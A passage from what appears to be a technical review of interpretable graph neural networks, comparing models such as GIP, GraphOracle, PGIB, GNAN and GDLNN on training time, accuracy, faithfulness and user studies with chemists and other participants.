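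### Training time

The clearest advantage of GIP over ProtGNN is speed. The table gives training times in minutes.

| Dataset | GIP | KerGNN | GSAT | GIB | ProtGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 7.2 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 11.7 | 160 |
| DD | 17.0 | 22.6 | 19.6 | 48.9 | 331 |
| COLLAB | 33.5 | 31.2 | 47.4 | 70.2 | 580 |
| GraphCycle | 4.3 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 18.1 | 196 |
| GraphFive | 7.6 | 7.0 | 13.3 | 19.1 | 78 |

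GIP trained 10 to 45 times as fast as ProtGNN on these datasets, most likely because it doesn't search the training graphs for fragments. PGIB doesn't get this speedup, since it still uses tree search to project its prototypes.

### More than one level of detail

GIP shows each graph at a single level of detail, which may be the wrong one. *From GNNs to Trees* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the GIP paper, notes that enzymes differ from other proteins at several levels, from functional groups to the packing of the whole molecule. Its model, TIF, coarsens a graph repeatedly. At each step it makes several slightly different versions of the clusters, and a small network selects which version to coarsen next. The explanation is the resulting series of graphs.

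TIF drops GIP's prototypes and predicts the label from the embedding at the end of the chosen path, so the user sees how the model simplified the graph but gets no typical example to compare it with. The published losses also seem to contain sign errors. Two terms should encourage different versions of the clusters and varied paths, but minimising them as printed, with positive weights, would make the versions alike and concentrate the choice on a single path.

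### Explaining a class through its dependence on subgraphs

PGIB and GIP both learn prototypes for each class, but their designers tested explanations mostly one graph at a time. GraphOracle, the alternative that Liu and colleagues proposed in August 2025, is meant to explain whole classes. The random walks that collect its subgraphs have nine or ten steps and start from the nodes with the most neighbours. GraphOracle then describes every graph by its dependency on each subgraph:

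dependency = exp(−d² / 2)

where d² is the squared distance between the two embeddings. Fully connected layers, usually two, turn these numbers into a label.

Despite its name, the dependency doesn't show whether the graph contains the subgraph. GraphOracle uses a sum readout, which in the earlier example gave a squared distance of 289 between the embeddings of the nitro group with its carbon and the nine-bond molecule. At that distance the dependency is less than 10⁻⁶², unless training brings the two embeddings closer together.

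Liu and colleagues ran the same masking test on GraphOracle, ProtGNN and PGIB. Each cell in the table gives two falls in the probability of the true label, in percentage points. The first is from masking the most important quarter of the subgraphs or prototypes, and the second is from keeping only that quarter. A faithful class explanation should have a high first number and a low second one. BACE contains molecules labelled by whether they inhibit an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease.

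| Dataset | ProtGNN | PGIB | GraphOracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 1, 5 | 0, 22 | 32, 0 |
| Mutagenicity | 0, 0 | 2, 14 | 21, 0 |
| BACE | 4, 12 | 4, 3 | 26, 0 |
| BA-2Motifs | 3, 13 | −1, 2 | 18, 6 |
| HIN | 0, 1 | 0, 32 | 17, 3 |

(The table leaves out a sixth dataset, BA-LRP, because the paper prints the same GraphOracle figures for it as for HIN when the important subgraphs are masked, and these don't fit its other results.)

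GraphOracle does much better on this test. There is no comparison with masking a random quarter of the subgraphs, but a random quarter would be unlikely to be both almost sufficient and this necessary. However, the explanation is long. Liu and colleagues show 100 extracted subgraphs for MUTAG, so the most important quarter is 25 subgraphs, while a quarter of ProtGNN's ten prototypes is only two or three.

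ProtGNN's results on Mutagenicity and HIN suggest that it learned duplicate prototypes, since neither removing the most important quarter of its prototypes nor keeping only that quarter changed much. Duplicates don't explain the results on BACE or BA-2Motifs, where keeping only the top quarter did more damage than removing it. There, ProtGNN's most important prototypes do seem to be a poor summary of what it uses.

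The comparison is less fair to PGIB, which reached only 54 per cent accuracy on BA-2Motifs in these experiments. That is little better than guessing, so masking can't show much about the reasons for its predictions. On MUTAG, PGIB's accuracy was 75 per cent, about 10 points lower than in its own paper.

GraphOracle's training also includes an entropy loss that encourages the model to assign every extracted subgraph confidently to one class. Liu and colleagues found that this made the explanations more faithful on all six datasets. But it pushes the model to treat neutral fragments as evidence. On MUTAG, GraphOracle's top subgraph for mutagenic molecules contained a nitro group, and the one for non-mutagenic molecules was a carbon chain. Liu and colleagues count both as correct, but carbon chains and nitro groups occur in both classes, so a chemist couldn't use either to predict the label.

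## Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Building the explanation into a graph classifier often lowers its accuracy on real data by a few points. Some models avoid this loss, and the published comparisons are too noisy to give a general figure. Several well-known comparisons show no loss, but they rely on tiny test sets and weak baselines.

### Why a bottleneck could hurt or help

A subgraph contains no information about the label that the whole graph lacks, so the best possible classifier given only subgraphs can't beat the best possible classifier given whole graphs. It does worse if the subgraph leaves out evidence. For example, a handful of nodes can't show whether red nodes outnumber blue ones in a large graph. High accuracy doesn't prove that the subgraph contained enough evidence, since a model with degenerate explanations can use an irrelevant node to encode the label.

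Trained models are never the best possible, though, and a smaller input can help when data is scarce. Suppose 500 irrelevant fragments each occur in eight training molecules, and the two classes are equally common. The chance that all eight molecules share a label is 1 in 128, so about four of these fragments will seem to predict the label perfectly. A classifier trained on whole molecules can learn these coincidences, and a good extractor would remove the fragments. But the extractor learns from the same molecules, so it may select those fragments instead.

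The same argument applies to new kinds of graphs, where a coincidental pattern in the training data no longer holds. The evidence from Spurious-Motif is mixed, since GSAT helped GIN there but seems to have harmed PNA when the spurious correlation was strongest.

Azzolin and colleagues added a rule channel to their subgraph models as a second route to the label, which should help if bottlenecks discard a lot of useful evidence. It gained at most two points on real datasets, so either the subgraph models were discarding little useful evidence or the rule channel couldn't recover it.

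### Comparisons with ordinary GNNs

*ProtGNN* has the cleanest design of the three main comparisons because it tests each encoder with and without prototypes. Besides GIN, the encoders are GCN, which takes a weighted average of neighbouring vectors, and GAT, a graph attention network. Graph-Twitter contains tweets labelled by sentiment. Each arrow goes from the ordinary network's percentage accuracy to ProtGNN's.

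| Dataset | GCN | GIN | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 73.3 → 76.7 | 93.3 → 90.7 | 75.0 → 78.3 |
| BBBP | 84.6 → 89.4 | 86.2 → 86.5 | 83.0 → 85.9 |
| Graph-SST2 | 89.7 → 89.9 | 92.2 → 92.0 | 88.1 → 89.1 |
| Graph-Twitter | 67.5 → 68.9 | 66.2 → 75.2 | 69.6 → 64.8 |

Prototypes raised accuracy in nine of the twelve cases, and the average gain over all twelve was 1.6 points. Nearly half of the total gain comes from one case, GIN on Graph-Twitter, and each figure is an average of only three runs. The choice of encoder mattered far more on MUTAG, where GIN beat GCN by 20 points. ProtGNN compares whole graphs with its prototypes, so these results don't measure how a subgraph bottleneck affects accuracy.

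*Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck* includes bottleneck models in its comparison. Every model uses a GIN encoder and has ten runs. The last column gives results for the better-performing version of PGIB.

| Dataset | GIN | ProtGNN | GIB | VGIB | GSAT | PGIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 80.5 | 80.5 | 79.0 | 81.0 | 80.9 | 85.5 |
| PROTEINS | 70.3 | 73.8 | 75.3 | 73.7 | 69.6 | 77.5 |
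| NCI1 | 75.0 | 74.1 | 64.7 | 63.8 | 68.1 | 78.3 |
| DD | 72.0 | 69.2 | 72.6 | 72.8 | 71.9 | 73.7 |

The loss of accuracy is clearest on NCI1, where GIB, VGIB and GSAT were 7 to 11 points less accurate than GIN. The dataset is large enough for a test set of about 411 molecules. PGIB was 3 points more accurate than GIN, but its compression loss has very little weight, so this result isn't good evidence that a tight bottleneck preserves accuracy.

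Wang and colleagues report averages of three runs for GIP and its competitors:

| Dataset | GCN | DiffPool | ProtGNN | GIB | GSAT | GIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 57.8 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 46.2 | 60.6 | 60.8 |
| DD | 75.9 | 80.0 | 78.3 | 76.5 | 73.6 | 79.5 |
| PROTEINS | 79.1 | 79.7 | 78.2 | 74.9 | 77.7 | 79.8 |
| MUTAG | 74.3 | 83.9 | 81.7 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 92.1 |
| COLLAB | 72.4 | 73.5 | 69.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 | 77.7 |

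GIP performs about as well as DiffPool on three datasets and better on two. GSAT's 20-point lead over GCN on MUTAG may not come from interpretability, because GIN, which the comparison leaves out, beat GCN by the same margin in the ProtGNN experiments. Rankings also depend on the metric. On COLLAB, CAL had the highest accuracy of all twelve models, 79.1 per cent, but the second-lowest F1 score.

### The same model in different papers

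GSAT's accuracy on MUTAG is 80.9 per cent in one of these papers and 94.4 in the other. The accuracy reported for ordinary GNNs varies just as much. Jeon and Park (2025) tested three of them on MUTAG in *GDLNN*, which introduces a classifier that looks for mined graph patterns.

| Model on MUTAG | *ProtGNN* | PGIB paper | GIP paper | *GDLNN* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 73.3 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 72.0 |
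| GIN | 93.3 | 80.5 | – | 94.0 |
| GAT | 75.0 | 73.5 | – | 90.0 |
| GIB | – | 79.0 | 91.0 | – |
| GSAT | – | 80.9 | 94.4 | – |

Comparing GSAT's 94.4 with GIN's 80.5 would suggest that a bottleneck raises the score by about 14 points, while comparing GSAT's 80.9 with GIN's 94.0 would suggest that a bottleneck lowers it by about 13.

Part of the explanation is that the test set, a tenth of MUTAG, has only about 19 molecules. If a model's true accuracy is 80 per cent, its measured accuracy on a test set that small varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 9 points. Averaging over ten runs reduces this variation, but PGIB's lead of 5 points over GIN is still only 1.7 times its standard error, if we treat the runs as independent.

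The protocols also differ. The ProtGNN, PGIB and GDLNN experiments all used 80 per cent of each dataset for training and 10 per cent for testing, but the number of runs was three for ProtGNN, ten for PGIB and five for GDLNN. The GIP paper doesn't state its split.

Even within the PGIB table, GSAT's score may come from a different test setup than the others. Every other MUTAG score in the table is a multiple of 0.5, as an average over ten test sets of 20 molecules must be. GSAT's is 80.88, which suggests a different split or number of runs.

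Tuning can matter more than the differences between models. Seo and colleagues tried three readouts for PGIB. On PROTEINS, its first version reached 77.1 per cent accuracy with a maximum readout, 72.3 with a mean and 60.9 with a sum. They report this comparison only for PGIB, which beat the best competitor on PROTEINS by about 2 points. The paper also gives two different accuracies for the first version on MUTAG with a maximum readout, 85.0 and 80.5 per cent.

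### Weak competitors and uninformative graphs

Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that such problems are common throughout graph learning. They criticise small datasets, inconsistent splits and new models tuned more carefully than the older ones they are compared with. Some papers report accuracy on the same validation data used to choose the settings.

To show the effect of comparing new models with an outdated baseline, they retrained GINE, a version of GIN that uses edge features, on PCQM4Mv2, a large set of molecules. Papers had cited an error of 0.1195 for GINE since 2021, but the retrained version's error was 0.0913. This 24 per cent reduction removed most of the apparent lead of newer architectures. They attribute it to tuning, but the new network also had six times as many parameters. Either way, an interpretable model that matches an old published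 figure may still be less accurate than an up-to-date ordinary GNN.

They also tested whether GNNs need the real bonds in three sets of molecules by replacing each molecule's bonds with a fixed, regular pattern of edges unrelated to its chemistry. The false edges gave a higher AUROC in three of nine comparisons and came within about a point in two more. On BBBP, the real bonds were better by 3 to 8 points. Where false edges work as well as real ones, a model can discard most of the structure without losing accuracy, so we can't use that dataset to measure how much a structural bottleneck reduces accuracy.

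Jeon and Park report similar evidence but don't highlight it. One of the models they compare with theirs is a neural network that pools the node features and passes no messages along the edges. It reached 80.1 per cent on Mutagenicity, where GIN reached 81.0, and 77.8 per cent on NCI1, where GIN reached 81.3.

The same network scored 99.8 per cent on BA-2Motifs, using each node's number of neighbours as its feature. A house has one more edge than a five-node cycle, so if the random parts of the graphs are equally large, counting edges is enough to separate the classes. Near-perfect accuracy on BA-2Motifs is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to recognise either motif.

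### Accuracy and the size of the explanation

The phrase "trade-off between accuracy and interpretability" can mean that smaller explanations lower accuracy, that more faithful explanations lower accuracy, or that faithful explanations are hard to read. A model can avoid one of these trade-offs and still face another.

Varying the restriction within one model tests the first claim more directly than comparing models that differ in many ways. For instance, SMGNN's accuracy on BA-2Motifs fell once the size penalty became strong enough.

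Seo and colleagues varied the weight of PGIB's compression loss on PROTEINS. Accuracy fell sharply at large weights and was also lower at zero than at a moderate weight. They conclude that too much compression loses evidence and too little lets in noise. This fits both arguments about bottlenecks, although PGIB's connectivity loss still restricts the subgraph when the compression weight is zero.

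They didn't measure fidelity at the different weights, so we can't tell whether the most accurate setting also gave the most faithful explanations. Their drawings for MUTAG suggest that strong compression loses important atoms. They do report fidelity for explanations of different sizes, but those tests change how much of a model's ranking counts as the explanation, not how strongly training compresses the graph.

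Wang and colleagues varied GIP's compression ratio, the share of nodes left after each merging step, from 0.1 to 0.5 and used one or two steps. For an average GraphCycle graph, these settings produce between about 3 and 149 clusters. Three clusters are too few to show a cycle of eight communities, and 149 would split each community into many pieces.

Accuracy and the confidence score that the paper calls "explanation accuracy" were both higher with a moderately small graph than at either extreme. But the confidence score doesn't measure faithfulness to GIP. The sweep also left out the similarity between GIP's prototypes and the true pattern, even though that pattern is known for GraphCycle.

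Size can also mean the number of prototypes. *ProtGNN* describes a trade-off in which using more prototypes per class improves accuracy but makes the explanation harder to understand. Its experiment measured only accuracy, which levelled off after five prototypes per class. In GIP, accuracy and the confidence score both rose and then fell as the number of prototypes increased from two to ten. The two measures responded differently on some datasets, and Wang and colleagues advise balancing them.

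### Accuracy and faithfulness

Some models avoid a subgraph bottleneck by restricting how they combine evidence. Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*, present GNAN, which extends generalised additive models to graphs. An additive model learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results. GNAN also learns how much influence a node has at each distance. For two classes, it computes

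score = Σ f(x_j) × ρ(distance from j to i) / (number of nodes at that distance from i), summed over all pairs of nodes i and j

f(x_j) is the sum of the feature curves for node j, and ρ is the distance curve. A sigmoid turns the score into a probability.

For a nitro group and its attached carbon, suppose f is 0.1 for carbon, 0.5 for nitrogen and 0.3 for oxygen, and ρ is 1 at distance 0, 0.5 at distance 1 and 0.2 at distance 2. The nitrogen has a weight of 1 at itself and 0.5 at each of its three neighbours, so it contributes 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25. Each oxygen contributes 0.41 and the carbon 0.14. The total is 2.21, which gives a probability of 90 per cent. The model calculates its prediction from these contributions, so no separate explainer has to estimate them.

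The drawback is that GNAN can't represent a nitro group as a unit. A nitrogen's contribution depends on its own type and its distances to other atoms, but not on their types. Replacing both oxygens with carbons would leave the nitrogen's contribution of 1.25 unchanged.

The published model for Mutagenicity consists of 14 values for the atom types, a distance curve and a constant. Calcium, sodium and lithium count towards mutagenicity, and nitrogen counts slightly against it. A chemist can see at once that this doesn't match how nitro groups work. Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach recommend using plots of a model's values and curves to find and correct mistakes.

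The GNAN paper reports that GNAN was the best or second-best of seven models on 9 of 13 tasks, and concludes that a model can be interpretable without losing much accuracy. GNAN had the lowest error on all three tasks that predict a numerical property of a molecule. But it was behind the best competitor on all four tasks that label whole graphs, by 0.7 points on PROTEINS, 0.9 on Mutagenicity, 2.2 on PTC and 3.6 on NCI1. The first two gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but the gap on NCI1 (76.9 against 80.5 per cent) is about three times the standard deviation.

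GNAN's result on Mutagenicity also depends on weak competitors. It scored 72.2 per cent against GIN's 69.4, but Jeon and Park got 81.0 from GIN on the same dataset, and Jürß and colleagues got 80.5 from an ordinary GNN. GNAN is 8 to 9 points below those figures.

More recent papers report the loss in accuracy more openly. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) introduces AMIGA, which replaces GNAN's distances with automatically mined motifs. AMIGA beat GNAN on eight of ten benchmarks, but ordinary GNNs still did better on most of the real-world ones. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) changes the network's layers so that each prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights that depend on the graph. It reports a slightly lower F1 than ordinary GIN.

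*GraphNNK* (2026) reports a gain instead. It replaces GIN's final layer with a weighted combination of similar training graphs, and at one point in training on NCI1 this raised accuracy from 77.9 to 82.7 per cent. Each node's only feature was its number of neighbours, so neither model had the atom types as input. Only the last step is interpretable, so a reader still can't see why the encoder represents two graphs as similar.

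GDLNN and an older model, PL4XGL, allow a closer comparison because they use the same kind of pattern. A pattern lists some nodes and edges and the range allowed for each of their features. The mining procedure starts with a whole training graph as the pattern, then repeatedly deletes parts or widens ranges for as long as the score doesn't fall:

score = matching graphs of the intended class / (all matching graphs + ε)

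The constant ε favours patterns that occur often. With ε = 1, a pattern found in 40 mutagenic and 2 non-mutagenic molecules scores 0.93, and one found in 3 mutagenic molecules and no others scores 0.75. With ε = 0.1, the rare pattern scores higher, at 0.97 compared with 0.95 for the common one.

PL4XGL labels a graph using the highest-scoring pattern that matches it and shows that pattern, so the explanation is exactly what decided the label. GDLNN checks a graph for many patterns, records each as one if present and zero if absent, and feeds the resulting list to a neural network. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

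| Dataset | Best of GCN, GIN and GAT | PL4XGL | GDLNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 81.0 | 76.9 | 81.1 |
| NCI1 | 81.3 | 72.7 | 83.3 |
| BBBP | 84.4 | 86.3 | 88.2 |
| BACE | 81.1 | 82.8 | 84.4 |
| PTC | 62.3 | 67.6 | 68.8 |
| ENZYMES | 65.9 | 50.0 | 68.3 |
| PROTEINS | 72.8 | 62.1 | 68.1 |

Combining many patterns added 11 points of accuracy on NCI1 and 18 on ENZYMES, but less than 2 on BBBP, BACE and PTC. However, GDLNN needs LIME, a post-hoc explainer that fits a simple model around a single prediction, to find which patterns mattered. GDLNN's explanations had worse fidelity than PL4XGL's, but better fidelity than SubgraphX's explanations of GIN at the same size. These results support Jeon and Park's view that GDLNN sacrifices some explainability for accuracy compared with PL4XGL.

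GDLNN's lead over ordinary GNNs is less certain. PL4XGL's scores don't vary between runs on any dataset, so either all five runs used the same split or PL4XGL ran only once. If the split was the same, the published confidence intervals don't include the variation that would come from choosing different test graphs.

Making a given architecture more faithful sometimes lowers its accuracy, but not always. Consistency training slightly raised the accuracy of GSAT and SMGNN and made their explanations more sufficient. Forcing irrelevant edges to exactly zero made RAGE more faithful without lowering its accuracy, but it sharply lowered GSAT's accuracy on Motif2. How much accuracy drops seems to depend largely on whether the restricted model is still easy to train.

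### Faithfulness and readability

A perfectly faithful explanation can be impossible to read, whatever the model's accuracy, because for some GNNs it has to be the whole graph.

GNAN has the same problem in a different form. Its plots describe the model completely on every dataset, but the number of plots grows with the number of features and classes. On Mutagenicity, they fit in one figure. On PubMed, the model sorts medical papers into three classes using 500 words as features, so it has 1,500 word curves and three distance curves. Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach show the curves for nine of the words. Those curves are accurate, but they explain the model only partially because they leave out the other 491 words.

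Each pattern in GDLNN is readable, but LIME selected between 5 and 1,000 patterns to explain a prediction. A person could check five patterns against what chemists know but is unlikely to check a thousand.

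## Do the explanations help the people who use them?

People who use a graph classifier may want to predict its answer for the next molecule, catch its mistakes, or find a hypothesis worth testing. A high faithfulness score isn't evidence that an explanation helps them do any of this, because it doesn't measure how they interpret the explanation. For example, a faithful explanation may show that a classifier relies on a coincidental correlation, but a chemist who mistakes the correlation for real chemistry could form a false hypothesis instead of catching the error.

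Only experiments with people can show whether the explanations help them, and most published experiments measure which explanation participants like rather than what they can do with it.

### Written rules and pictures

In *GNNXEMPLAR*, Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to choose between written rules and pictures of subgraphs. They studied node classification, in which a GNN labels single nodes of one large network, such as the users of a website. Their method picks typical nodes of each class, and a language model then writes a rule that covers the nodes most like them.

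The 60 participants had a background in computing or engineering and at least basic knowledge of machine learning. Each saw five pairs of explanations for a whole class, one as text and one as a picture, and chose the one they preferred. They chose the text in 200 of 300 comparisons, and 45 of them chose it more often than the picture. On one question, where the researchers had deliberately used a small, simple picture, the vote was 36 to 24, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

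To keep the comparison fair, Armgaan and colleagues left node features out of the rules, since a picture can't show hundreds of them. But the instructions asked participants to consider whether an explanation would apply to all nodes of the class, which favours a general rule over a drawing of an example. They also told participants that there were no right or wrong answers, so the study can't show that anyone understood the GNN better after reading a rule. The preference for rules might be weaker for molecules, because a drawing of 30 atoms is closer to the simple picture than to the crowded networks in the other questions, and chemists read such drawings every day.

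In the same paper, an explanation exposed an error. One of the GNNs predicts which users of a question-and-answer site will stay active. Inactive users are mostly connected to active ones, but the explanation's rule for the inactive class required at least half of a user's neighbours to be inactive. The rule looked wrong, yet the full set of rules matched 92 per cent of the GNN's predictions. When the researchers plotted some neighbourhoods, they found that the GNN was labelling the active neighbours of inactive users as inactive too. The explanation helped them diagnose the error, but they had designed the method, knew which pattern to expect, and needed the plots to complete the diagnosis.

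*GraphXAIN* (Cedro and Martens, 2024) uses a language model to turn GNNExplainer's output into a short narrative. Twenty machine-learning researchers and practitioners rated the original output (a subgraph with feature scores), the narrative, and both together on scales from 1 to 5. The explanations were for two node-level tasks, predicting whether a basketball player earns more than the median and predicting how highly viewers rate a film.

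| Rating | Subgraph and scores | Narrative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Increases trust | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Gives insight | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Satisfying | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Increases confidence | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Convincing | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Good for telling others | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Would use it | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

The combination was rated significantly higher than the original output on all eight scales. The narrative alone was rated significantly higher on four: how understandable, satisfying and convincing it was, and how good it was for telling others.

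The narratives, however, add reasons that are not in the explanation. One attributes a player's predicted high salary partly to his position as a small forward, and adds that such players are known for versatility and often earn more. GNNExplainer provided no such reason. Its highest score was for another position, power forward–centre (0.615, compared with 0.599 for small forward), which the narrative doesn't mention. A language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any list of features, so a high score for "convincing" is not clear evidence that the explanation is good.

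### Chemists and highlighted atoms

*Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity* (2021), whose GNN predicts properties of whole molecules, is the study closest to the models in the earlier sections. Fifteen medicinal chemists at Bayer answered 24 questions such as "Which atoms drive the low solubility of the molecule?" Ten were about solubility, eight about how a molecule divides between fat and water, and six about melting point. Each question showed one molecule coloured in four ways, in random order, and the chemists could also answer that none convinced them.

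One colouring was random. Another came from class activation mapping (CAM), which scores each atom by multiplying its final embedding by the weights of the output layer. The other two came from variants of CAM applied to a GNN trained with two extra constraints. One makes the embeddings of a molecule's atoms differ, and the other makes the output layer use fewer of the numbers in an embedding.

The chemists chose both colourings from the constrained GNN more often than chance (p = 0.01 and p < 0.001). They did not clearly distinguish ordinary CAM from the random colouring (p = 0.07), even though ordinary CAM had scored an AUROC of 0.99 on a synthetic task of finding benzene rings. A nearly perfect plausibility score on an easy benchmark was therefore weak evidence that experts would accept the method's output on a property they work with.

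The constraints reduced the share of variation that the model could predict in all ten properties in its training data. For one measure of solubility, the share fell from 0.52 to 0.43.

It's less clear what the chemists' preference means. The question was about the molecule, not the GNN, so they were judging how plausible the colourings were. The constrained GNN may have learned chemistry closer to their intuition, or its colourings may have been tidier. The researchers also removed molecules for which the predictions were badly wrong, so the survey can't show whether colourings help people notice bad predictions.

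*Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) shows the same limitation more clearly. Participants read a film review and its sentiment, then picked the best of several highlighted word graphs. The instructions described a good explanation as concise, informative and the rational cause of the sentiment. If a GNN relied on punctuation, someone following these instructions would reject a faithful explanation of it.

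Experts also agree more on some questions than on others, so a vote among chemists is not an equally good standard for every property. In *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark about which structural feature best explains a chemical effect, at least five of eight experts chose the labelled answer on 94 per cent of questions. The Bayer chemists disagreed more, especially about melting point, which may not be due to any small group of atoms.

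Chemists may also want explanations other than coloured atoms. In *Human interpretable structure-property relationships in chemistry using explainable machine learning*, five chemistry graduate students scored explanations of models that were not specifically GNNs. They rated feature-importance plots as specific to the data but hard to interpret, and often labelled them not useful for further research.

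An explanation can also show a similar molecule that gets the opposite label. *Global Human-guided Counterfactual Explanations for Molecular Properties via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) generates such molecules for graph classifiers and asks chemists to comment on examples. For a molecule that the GNN classified as active against HIV, the chemists pointed out a system of three fused rings that resembles known drugs. This agrees with chemical knowledge, but molecule size alone is almost enough to classify the AIDS dataset that the example came from. The GNN could therefore have relied on the number of atoms, and the chemists would still have made the same comment.

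### Predicting what the model will do

A more direct test is whether people can predict a model's output, which researchers call simulatability. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes this test as a shift from evaluating internal faithfulness to evaluating usefulness.

*Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) came close to testing this for GNNs. Ten people looked at explanations of how a GNN had sorted five papers in a citation network by topic. For each paper, they saw one subgraph that reproduced the GNN's prediction well and one that reproduced it badly, along with smaller versions missing a supposedly important part. They accepted the subgraphs that reproduced the prediction well much more readily, and even more so if removing the part changed the prediction a lot. But every graph came with a chart of the GNN's output, so participants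 could compare the charts without predicting anything themselves. The result shows that people value faithfulness when they can see it, but users normally can't see it.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, did make people predict. Their models classified film reviews by sentiment and people by income, so the evidence is indirect for graphs, but the design is worth copying. Thirty-two students who had taken a computing or statistics course gave 2,166 answers in two kinds of test:

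- In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again.
- In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output, and predicted the output for an edited version of that input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

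In the forward test, students never saw explanations for the inputs on which they had to predict the model's output. This matters for self-explainable GNNs because, in the colour example, anyone who saw the green node marked could learn to answer "negative" without understanding the model. The researchers also included equal numbers of right and wrong model outputs, so that students couldn't succeed by guessing the true label.

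The table shows the change in students' accuracy after seeing explanations, in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. Anchor gives a rule under which the model's output rarely changes, and the decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that reverses the output.

| Explanation | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
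| Prototypes | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| All four combined | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only prototypes produced a clear gain, and only in the counterfactual test. This is modest evidence, because ten comparisons would produce at least one such result by chance about 40 per cent of the time if they were independent. When Hase and Bansal combined both tests, LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 points.

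For a review that began "A bittersweet film", the closest prototype was a review of a different film, and the model identified no important words. Readers could not tell what the two reviews had in common or which edits would change the output. A chemist can have the same problem when a graph model matches a molecule to a prototype by its embedding.

Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons for the model's output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more correct predictions. On the income data, prototypes had the lowest average rating of the five methods. The combined explanations were among the best rated on both datasets, but didn't clearly help. If the same is true of graphs, we can't use the preferences that Armgaan and colleagues and Cedro and Martens recorded to determine which format helps people understand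 a GNN.

Some researchers test explanations on models instead of people. Teufel, Torresi and Friederich (2023), in *Quantifying the Intrinsic Usefulness of Attributional Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, judge an explanation by whether it helps teach a concept to a student, and use other GNNs as the students because human trials are expensive. These tests are easy to repeat, but a GNN can learn from patterns in relevance scores that no person would notice. Language models are also risky substitutes, since *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* finds that they can bypass the explanations they are supposed to use.

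Cluster concepts also need this kind of test. For HELP and SCN, a decision tree made the predictions. A person given the same concepts might do much worse, or might recognise a nitro group and do better.

### Hypotheses in medicine

The best example of an explanation leading to a discovery comes from antibiotics. According to the review *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, Wong and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search to extract the substructures behind a GNN's predictions, which led them to a new structural class of compounds that act against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria. The compounds also worked in infected mice. These experiments confirm that the compounds work, whether or not the substructures were faithful to the GNN. They don't show that the explanations were necessary, since an earlier deep-learning search had found the antibiotic halicin without any.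 The substructures did give the researchers a class of related molecules to investigate.

Comparing explanations with existing measurements is a weaker check, but it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs’ Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions* (Mahindran, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the atoms highlighted by four explainers with three-dimensional structures of drugs bound to proteins. The explainers agreed only modestly with each other, but the atoms they agreed on were often in direct contact with the protein. For one family of targets, up to 76 per cent of these atoms were within 2 ångströms of the binding pocket.

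Researchers have less to check explanations against when a model makes diagnoses from brain scans. *PIME* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) represents a brain as a graph of 116 or 200 regions, joined where their activity is strongly correlated. Its model compares this graph with seven prototypes for each diagnosis. After training, a tree search removes regions while keeping the graph's embedding close to the chosen prototype, which leaves about 10 to 16 regions as the explanation.

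Some of their claims are based on measurements. PIME was 72 per cent accurate at recognising autism in scans from hospitals it had not trained on, about one percentage point better than the best competitor. The selected regions were also fairly stable. When the researchers doubled the number of prototypes, nine of the ten listed regions stayed the same. (They report this as a Jaccard similarity of 90 per cent, but nine shared regions out of eleven distinct regions in total is 82 per cent.) With a different map of brain regions, the similarity was 80 per cent, compared with 60 and 30 per cent for two earlier models.

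The medical meaning of the regions PIME identifies is an inference. Its prototypes for mild cognitive impairment, which can precede Alzheimer's disease, emphasised the hippocampus and nearby areas. Zhang and colleagues describe the regions as consistent with established findings, but they made this comparison themselves, without a panel of clinicians, and leave testing on new patients at several centres to future work. Researchers have linked many brain regions to these disorders, so a list of 10 to 16 would probably include some of those regions anyway.

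Agreement with the literature also can't help with individual patients. PIME distinguished mild cognitive impairment from healthy ageing with 73 per cent accuracy, so about 27 of every 100 people got the wrong label. The search can produce a compact set of regions for them too, and if those regions look just as familiar, the explanation could make a doctor more confident in a wrong diagnosis.
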